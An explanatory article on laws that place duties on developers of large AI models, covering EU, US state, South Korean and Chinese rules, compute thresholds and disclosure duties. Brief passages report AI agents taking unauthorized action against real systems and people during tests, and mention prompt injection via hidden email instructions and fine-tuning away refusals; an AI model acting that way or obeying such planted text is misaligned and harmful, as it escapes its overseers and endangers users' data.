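# Regulating large AI models: developers' quality and safety duties, filing regimes and open release

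## Why some laws regulate the model and not only its uses

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, cost a great deal to train but little to reuse, so one company trains a model and many others build products on it. Most laws that affect AI regulate these products, such as hiring software and medical devices, and how people use them. Since 2022, a smaller group of laws has placed duties on whoever trains a model and makes it available, regardless of what others build with it. The European Union, California and South Korea have these model-level rules in force, and rules in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. China regulates much the same companies through a filing system for public AI services.

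Some laws require only that a company publish a document, while others make it deal with a regulator before launch. All these duties are based to some degree on the idea that a regulator can usefully judge a model apart from its uses, but many specialists dispute this.

### Model, system, service, use

A model is produced by training, in which a computer runs huge numbers of examples through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions improve. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which is the plan for combining them. It defines a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80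 regulatory and technical documents before proposing these definitions.

ChatGPT in early 2023 illustrates the difference between a model, a system, a service and a use. The model was GPT-3.5, a set of weights that did nothing until other software fed it text. The system was ChatGPT, which combined those weights with a chat window and other software. OpenAI provided a service when it opened ChatGPT to anyone with an account. Uses of that service included a student asking for an essay and a lawyer asking for a draft letter.

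Which of these levels a regulator acts on affects which problems it can fix. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had collected to train GPT-3.5, and let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. By then, as Sun and colleagues point out, the data may already have been part of the model itself, beyond the reach of a remedy aimed at the service. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model, because components of their own system had elicited the output. A duty on the model's developer suits the Italian problem but would have done little about AlienChat.

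A developer, or "provider" in EU law, trains a model and makes it available. A downstream developer modifies that model or builds a product on it, often by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of task-specific data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators favor it as a measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its code and training data are also open.

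In the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. In US state laws, a frontier model is one trained with more than a specified amount of compute.

### The case for rules on the model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early argument for regulating models themselves. The white paper lists 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It begins by observing that most existing or proposed AI rules govern settings such as policing or critical infrastructure. Such rules work on organisations a regulator can identify, but the paper gives three reasons why they would miss some of the most severe risks.

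One reason is that nobody fully knows what a new model can do. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more compute and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly. The paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute this. There are too many possible tasks to test them all, and users keep finding abilities and faults after release. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, turned out to improve its answers. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found a nonsense string that made it malfunction.

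Safeguards are also unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out the user's data.

The third reason is that dangerous models can spread beyond their developers' control. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Thieves can also take weights before any release. Once a dangerous model has spread, the people most likely to abuse it are criminals and hostile governments, whom no sector regulator supervises. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to begin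 during development, which is also when a single known company still holds the weights.

The case for regulating the model itself was made on public safety grounds, but part of it also applies to ordinary defects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) says that a model's capabilities are fixed in training, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. Its example is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate such images depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. If the developer corrects the fault, everyone who takes the new version gets the correction. Otherwise, each downstream firm has to discover the fault and work around it.

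Events since 2023 have strengthened the safety argument. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A rule that applied only once a customer used a product would have come too late to prevent them.

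Another reason to regulate the model is that knowledge about it is unevenly spread. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a study of California's law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management, but makes them disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies the means to check. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), developers know their models' limits and failure modes but not how customers will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know the limits. Commercial confidentiality keeps developers' knowledge from reaching users. Requiring developers to document their models would partly solve this, but it cannot supply what developers themselves do not know, and Reed and colleagues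 oppose putting the whole burden on any one party.

### The case for rules on uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that fine-tuning, prompting and other adaptation shape what a model does, so testing the model alone cannot reveal concrete harms or show who should answer for them. The paper criticizes SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. In the critics' view, nobody can answer that question well without knowing who will use the model, through what product and with what checks.

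*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a good score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is poor evidence of how a model will behave in situations the test did not include. The paper proposes that regulators sort fields of application into a high-risk tier, in which a human must stay involved, and a low-risk tier, which is left to users with suitable warnings.

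The policy writer Anton Leicht makes a more political version of the argument, which Schwab and colleagues present in order to test. Most countries host no leading developer. Leicht argues that they cannot bind American companies against the US government's wishes and would do better to govern how AI is deployed at home. Most have taken that approach. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, counting the EU as one, and found that only the EU legally requires a model developer to evaluate its model. Prohibitions addressed what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. The drawback of regulating use, they note, is that enforcement can begin only after harm has occurred.

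Even Anderljung and colleagues accept much of the critics' premise that harm depends on how a model is used. The same copywriting ability can help someone write a company memo or a harmful propaganda campaign, and developers can't distinguish the two uses while building the model.

The dispute looks less stark when the harms are separated by type. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) distinguishes concerns that hold across many uses of a model, such as toxic or stereotyped output, from those that belong to one field, such as medical malpractice. If a hospital's assistant gives bad advice on doses, a health regulator knows the hospital, can test the assistant in its setting and can order changes. Rules on use seem sufficient there, and probably better than rules on the model. They are much less effective when a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because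 the person who would break the rule won't register with anyone. The objection to SB 1047 still has some force in that second case, since a developer who tests for catastrophic misuse is partly guessing what strangers will try. But that is a reason for better tests and for monitoring after release, and it doesn't show that rules on use would be enough.

American legislators have more or less accepted this division. The three state laws cover only catastrophic risk, which broadly means mass casualties or very large property losses, and leave hiring, credit and medicine to other laws. The EU's rules are broader and place some documentation duties on nearly all general-purpose models.

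### What a law can make a developer do

Legislators have six main instruments, listed here from the lightest constraint to the heaviest:

- Disclosure obliges the developer to publish information about a model, or to give it to customers or officials.
- A technical standard sets a requirement for how the developer tests or secures a model, or for what the model must achieve.
- Notification obliges the developer to tell a regulator that a model exists or meets a threshold, without waiting for approval.
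- Filing, in the Chinese sense, is a procedure that a public generative AI service must complete with the internet regulator if it runs on its provider's own or self-hosted model.
- Licensing forbids training or release until an authority has given permission.
- A power to withdraw lets an authority order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market.

The order is rough, because a demanding standard can burden a developer far more than a notification, and the categories blur at the edges. New York's statute, for example, resembles a licence but is in substance closer to notification. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers such things as ownership, addresses and contact details, and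 the section sets no safety test for the developer to pass.

Licensing is the most disputed instrument. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points at which a government could require approval: before training, before the release of weights, and before customers get access through an API, the interface by which other software calls the model. It bases these on the American regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. They worried that early rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and that regulation could entrench the leading companies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues for starting with mandated transparency, a lighter form of regulation, because the technology changes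 faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

### From 2022 to December 2026

China acted first, with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022 and created a registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers synthetic images, audio and text, followed in January 2023, and the Interim Measures for generative AI services in August 2023. These rules apply to services offered to the public, but they also affect the model, because the provider is responsible for what the model generates.

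The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A few weeks earlier, the EU published its Code of Practice, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes as voluntary guidance that developers can use to demonstrate compliance.

In the absence of federal legislation, US states acted. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law omits the older bill's heaviest requirements: a full shutdown capability, obligations that applied before training began, and annual outside audits. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and large developers must publish a safety framework, which is a written policy on how they assess and manage severe risks.

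New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order intended to override state AI laws, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and in March Hochul signed an amendment that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. In June, Illinois legislators sent their governor a bill, SB 315, that restored the annual independent audit California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three state laws together form a de facto national standard because developers are unlikely to build separate models for separate states.

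New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). By December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive framework, but members were circulating drafts, some of which would displace the state laws.

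The table lists the main regimes by start date. Only the first four rows were in force in December 2026.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Regulator | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | CAC, with other ministries | 15 August 2023 |
| EU: AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable | AI Office, part of the European Commission | 2 August 2025 |
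| California: SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties for large companies | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer products using it, with safety duties above a compute threshold | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties for large companies | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
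| Illinois: SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties for large companies | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

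## Which models are covered

Legislators have to identify the few models that matter before anyone has tested them. The EU, South Korea and the American states start with training compute, and California and New York also consider the developer's revenue. China instead considers whether a service offered to the public could sway or mobilise people. The same model can therefore be subject to heavy duties in the EU but none in California.

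### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold, but guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 provide one. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. A draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, so the final version covers fewer models. The guidelines cite eight small models for comparison, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that their training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

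The compute threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images falls outside the rules however much compute it took to train, and a smaller model with broad abilities can still be covered. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act itself sets the second threshold, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, the EU's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Its provider has extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

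When a provider notifies the Commission that a model has reached the threshold, it can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The extra duties apply from the time the model reaches the threshold, and they end when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. Contesting the presumption therefore does not delay the duties.

Designation works in the other direction. The Commission can classify a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

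- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the compute used
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access, and its number of registered end users

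This power matters most for a model that takes little compute to train but is unusually capable. The Commission has been slow to elaborate on it. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document in which the Commission moved the designation criteria down its list of priorities for 2026.

A model can be covered even if its developer never releases it. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) therefore warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is exempt.

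### The American states and South Korea

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, chiefly the safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", which according to the National Law Review is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large company that trains only models below the compute threshold has no duties under the law.

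The law also does not cover everything that a covered company's models do. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The amended law keeps a compute threshold of 10^26 operations but uses California's revenue threshold for its main duties. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January.

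California may change its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The statute requires it to consider the thresholds used in international standards and federal law (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). Only the legislature can adopt the department's recommendations.

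South Korea's enforcement decree also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, but applies it to AI systems rather than models. The system must also meet criteria on how advanced its technology is and how much risk it poses to life, safety or basic rights. In effect, the Korean ministry judges capability before the safety duties apply, whereas the EU presumes capability and lets the provider contest that presumption.

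### China's test

China's Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing from any generative AI service that has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older internet rules. Provisions issued in 2018 apply it to forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, and to any other service that lets the public express opinions or could mobilise people to act. A public chatbot easily fits that description.

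The Interim Measures cover only public services, regardless of the model's size. A public chatbot with one billion parameters can need a filing, while a far larger model that a company uses only in its own laboratory does not. This rule suits a regulator worried about what citizens read, but it would be a poor way to find a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

### Working out where a model falls

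Training compute can be estimated from two numbers that developers often publish:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct that parameter. The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. For a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of them at a time, the correct input is the number of active parameters.

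Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25. Both are close in size to models that Meta released in 2024.

| Test | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose: 10^23 | Over, by 63 times | Over, by about 380 times |
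| EU, systemic risk: 10^25 | Under, at 63% of the line | Over, by 3.8 times |
| California, New York, South Korea: 10^26 | Under, at 6% | Under, at 38% |
| China | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |

In the EU, the smaller model's provider has only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. It must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some of these duties do not apply to open-source releases. The larger model's provider has all of those duties plus the systemic-risk ones. If it put the model on the EU market before 2 August 2025, it must comply by 2 August 2027. Neither model triggers any duty in California, New York or South Korea, even if its developer earns many billions of dollars.

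Training on more data could change these results. The 70-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 with about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15, and the larger model would need about 41 trillion to reach 10^26. The formula also omits synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which a recital to the AI Act counts towards the total, so a developer near a threshold needs a fuller account.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

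A downstream developer who fine-tunes someone else's model does not usually become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer becomes a provider when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification as likely to meet this test if it used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

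For the 405-billion-parameter model, the one-third threshold is about 1.26 × 10^25 operations, enough to train all its parameters on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tuned it on one billion tokens of its own documents would use about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold. A modifier that reached the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data, not the whole model. But the total compute used to train the resulting model would be at least 5 × 10^25 operations, so the systemic-risk presumption would apply to it as well.

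Freshfields explains that a modifier that does not know the original compute figure and cannot estimate it uses one third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other. For the larger model, this substitute threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, so a modifier without the true figure becomes a provider at roughly a quarter of the compute that would otherwise be required.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not state whether successive modifications count together. If a company made four modifications of 4 × 10^24 operations each, none would reach 1.26 × 10^25 alone, but their total would. The Act's emphasis on a model's whole life cycle suggests that they should count together.

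A more serious problem is that the rule becomes laxer as models grow. Someone could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to change the 405-billion-parameter model, more than the EU's entire systemic-risk threshold, without reaching the one-third mark. Fine-tuning away a model's trained refusals takes very little compute. The rule works well for sparing ordinary businesses but is a poor test of whether a change is dangerous. The one-third figure is only a guide, though, so the Commission could still rely on the change in risk itself.

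### How many models are above each line

When the guidelines appeared in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed that threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The number will have grown since.

The figures for the 10^25 threshold are weaker. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand count of more than 30 models. Epoch published a similar figure in mid-2025, so 30 is best treated as a minimum. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

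There is no good count for the 10^26 threshold, partly because leading developers now rarely publish their compute. Using outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues placed no developer from the twenty jurisdictions they covered at or above that level. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fell short. The developers that reach it are therefore probably all American or Chinese. Their leading models are now at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

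### Objections to counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote the standard defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They argue that compute is easy to estimate in advance, tracks capability reasonably well, and is hard for developers to avoid using. They recommend it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, not as a way to measure how dangerous a model is or decide what its developer should do about it.

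Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that training compute works even as a filter. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports her view that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not consistently rise with compute. This seems right across several years, because good small models now outperform much larger old ones. The relationship is much closer among models of the same year, which are the ones a regulator usually needs to compare. Hooker's objection is strongest against a fixed threshold that stays in the law for years.

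Distillation is one way around a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which should include producing those answers, but apparently not the compute used to train the large model. New York's 2025 text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no such clause.

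A developer can also spend compute when the model runs instead of when it trains, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Neither the EU's threshold nor the American ones count this compute. Ansari suggests that an ability which would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. The ratio is only illustrative, but longer reasoning clearly reduces the training compute needed. Users have to pay for the extra compute with every question, which limits the risk somewhat, though it protects least against a well-funded attacker.

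The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time. If better methods cut it to a third each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later, and models with that capability would drop below the American thresholds without becoming any safer. Meanwhile, the compute used for frontier models keeps rising. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that it doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in twenty months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, while missing models that need less compute to reach capabilities that once caused alarm.

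The EU can correct both errors case by case. A provider whose model is over 10^25 but well behind the leading models can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold. The 405-billion-parameter model seems a fair candidate for rebuttal, since the best models now use over twenty times its compute. California has no equivalent process, so until its legislature acts, the law does not cover a model under 10^26, however capable it is. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a first filter is much stronger where a second step follows it.

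Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute figures that developers report. Ansari's hardware paper found that neither the EU nor the US nor the UK had an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect unreported training runs. In November 2026, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build this capacity (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

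Developers' claims about training compute can already be roughly checked. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model and use the formula 6 × parameters × tokens to judge whether the developer's figure is plausible. Cloud companies keep billing records of the chips each customer used. Software has recognised AI training jobs with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Counters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. For now, a regulator could probably catch a developer that reported a tenth of its true compute, but not one that underreported by 20% to stay below a threshold.

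### Whether the EU has moved its threshold

The systemic-risk threshold is still 10^25, although governments and experts have pressed for a change for more than a year. The Commission could change it through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. A study by Erben and others, cited by Ansari, recommended 10^26 with periodic reviews. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but in April the Commission had still not committed to an update. The amending act that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed rules for high-risk systems and added two bans. It rolled back nothing already in force,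 according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt the 405-billion-parameter model from the systemic-risk duties. On Schwab and colleagues' estimates, it would also exempt every developer based in the EU, which makes the French position easy to understand. The Commission would then supervise only foreign companies under its strictest rules, unless it used its power to designate other models as posing systemic risk.

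David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made the same argument on 30 November 2026 against a proposed American threshold of 10^25 operations, saying it would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a well-run training job. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost around $14 million and 10^26 around $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. So Sacks is right that a 10^25 threshold would cover some fairly small companies. How much that hurts them depends on the duties attached, and a short published report costs very little compared with a $14 million training run.

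### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The law would apply to a company, for instance once its spending on AI research and development passes some very large sum, and would regulate its conduct as a whole. Much of what matters for safety belongs to the company rather than to any one model, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and its decision-making. A company could not avoid the law through distillation or run-time compute, because it would stay covered whatever it trained. Small developers would be exempt without any dispute over FLOP counts.

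The choice of financial measure matters a great deal, though. California's $500 million test is based on revenue, which doesn't reflect what a company is building. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model at 10^27 operations and sell almost nothing in its first year. It would have to publish a transparency report in California but not a safety framework. New York's original test, based on compute spending, would have covered that start-up, and the state lost this useful coverage when it switched to revenue.

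A company test would still not cover a small team that modified someone else's open-weight model into a dangerous one, and compute thresholds usually wouldn't either. Outside China, the EU's power to designate a model is the only one of these tests that could cover that team, and only if the Commission learned of the model and the team had placed it on the EU market.

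## What developers must document and disclose

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official text of the EU's four ordinary duties for general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for downstream developers, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk need to provide only the copyright policy and the summary. In California, SB 53 covers safety disclosures and an older law, AB 2013, covers training data.

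### Technical documentation in the EU

*Annex XI* of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must also explain how and why it made its main design choices, where it got the training data and how it filtered the data, and report the compute and energy used. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider keeps this documentation and shares it only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it.

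Downstream developers receive a shorter list of information, set out in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The list omits compute, energy and the reasons for design choices, but adds practical details such as how the model works with other software. The information is meant to help them understand the model's abilities and limits well enough to meet their own duties under the Act.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) combines the two lists in a single Model Documentation Form, which marks who may see each item. A company that signs this part of the Code must have the information ready when it releases the model and keep old versions for ten years afterwards. It gives downstream developers their items without being asked and normally answers their further questions within 14 days. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each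 of its requests and may ask only for what it strictly needs. Providers that have not signed must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

The form presents the same fact at different levels of precision for different readers. The table applies the form to the model discussed earlier, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The last column shows what the separate public summary would have to contain.

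| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.05 × 10^11 | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion | Not required |
| Training text | 1.56 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Not required | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Not required | Not required |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as 3–6 months | Not required | Not required |
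| Training energy | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Not required | Not required |
| Steps to detect bias in the data | Description | Description | Not required | Not required |
| Cleaning and filtering of the data | Description | Description | Description | Only steps to remove illegal content |

Annex XII says downstream developers should receive the number of parameters, but the form gives them only a range, presumably because Article 53 protects confidential business information. A company building a recruitment tool would have to ask to see what the provider did about bias in the training data.

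The form also has no field for test results, which is a larger gap. Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation, but Annex XI specifies them only for models with systemic risk. A firm choosing between two smaller models for a medical product would therefore learn each model's maximum input length, but not its error rate.

The energy figures will also be hard to compare. Until the Commission sets a method, each provider chooses and describes its own, and can enter "N/A" if its cloud supplier withholds critical data. In April 2026 the Commission asked developers to contribute to a study of energy use, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026).

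### The copyright policy and the public summary

EU copyright law generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Website owners usually opt out through a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should leave alone. The provider must explain in its copyright policy how it finds and respects these opt-outs, but the Act does not require it to publish the policy.

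The training summary is the only one of the four documents that the provider must publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires it by the time the model enters the EU market, both on the provider's website and wherever the public can get the model. The summary covers every stage from initial training to fine-tuning, and the provider must update it at least every six months if it keeps training the model on new data that changes the summary. How much detail it must contain depends on where the data came from:

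- For public datasets, the provider names and links each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. It describes the rest in general terms.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it states only that it has such licences and what type of content they cover.
- For other private datasets, such as those bought from data brokers, it gives names only if they are already publicly known.
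- For websites it crawled itself, it names the crawler, describes how the crawler behaves and when it ran, and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For user data, it states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
- For synthetic data, it names any general-purpose models on the market whose output it used, and describes any others.

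The summary for a large text model might therefore state "more than 10 trillion tokens", name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a large dataset, and answer "yes" to the question about licences. The provider would not have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources or identify any individual book or article.

### California's two disclosure laws

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can include all of this in the document it already publishes with a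 new model, usually called a model card or system card.

The law does not require the report to cover training data, compute, model size or energy use. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The public can therefore see that something is missing, which it cannot do with the EU's form.

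AB 2013 took effect on the same day as SB 53, 1 January 2026, but applies much more widely. It has no compute or revenue threshold, and covers generative AI systems and services that are offered to Californians and were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier has no duties under SB 53, but would have to describe the model's training data under AB 2013 if it offered a service built on the model in California. AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

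The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, their sources or owners, their approximate size, the collection period, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. Some of these requirements go further on paper than the EU summary, which does not require developers to name the owners of licensed data. But California supplies no template and requires no list of crawled domains, so a developer can satisfy much of the law with a few general sentences. The statute also has no trade-secret clause like SB 53's and no penalty of its own.

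### Whether developers disclose

Disclosure by the largest developers seems to have worsened before these laws had much effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers revised the indicators between the two editions, so part of the fall may reflect harder criteria.

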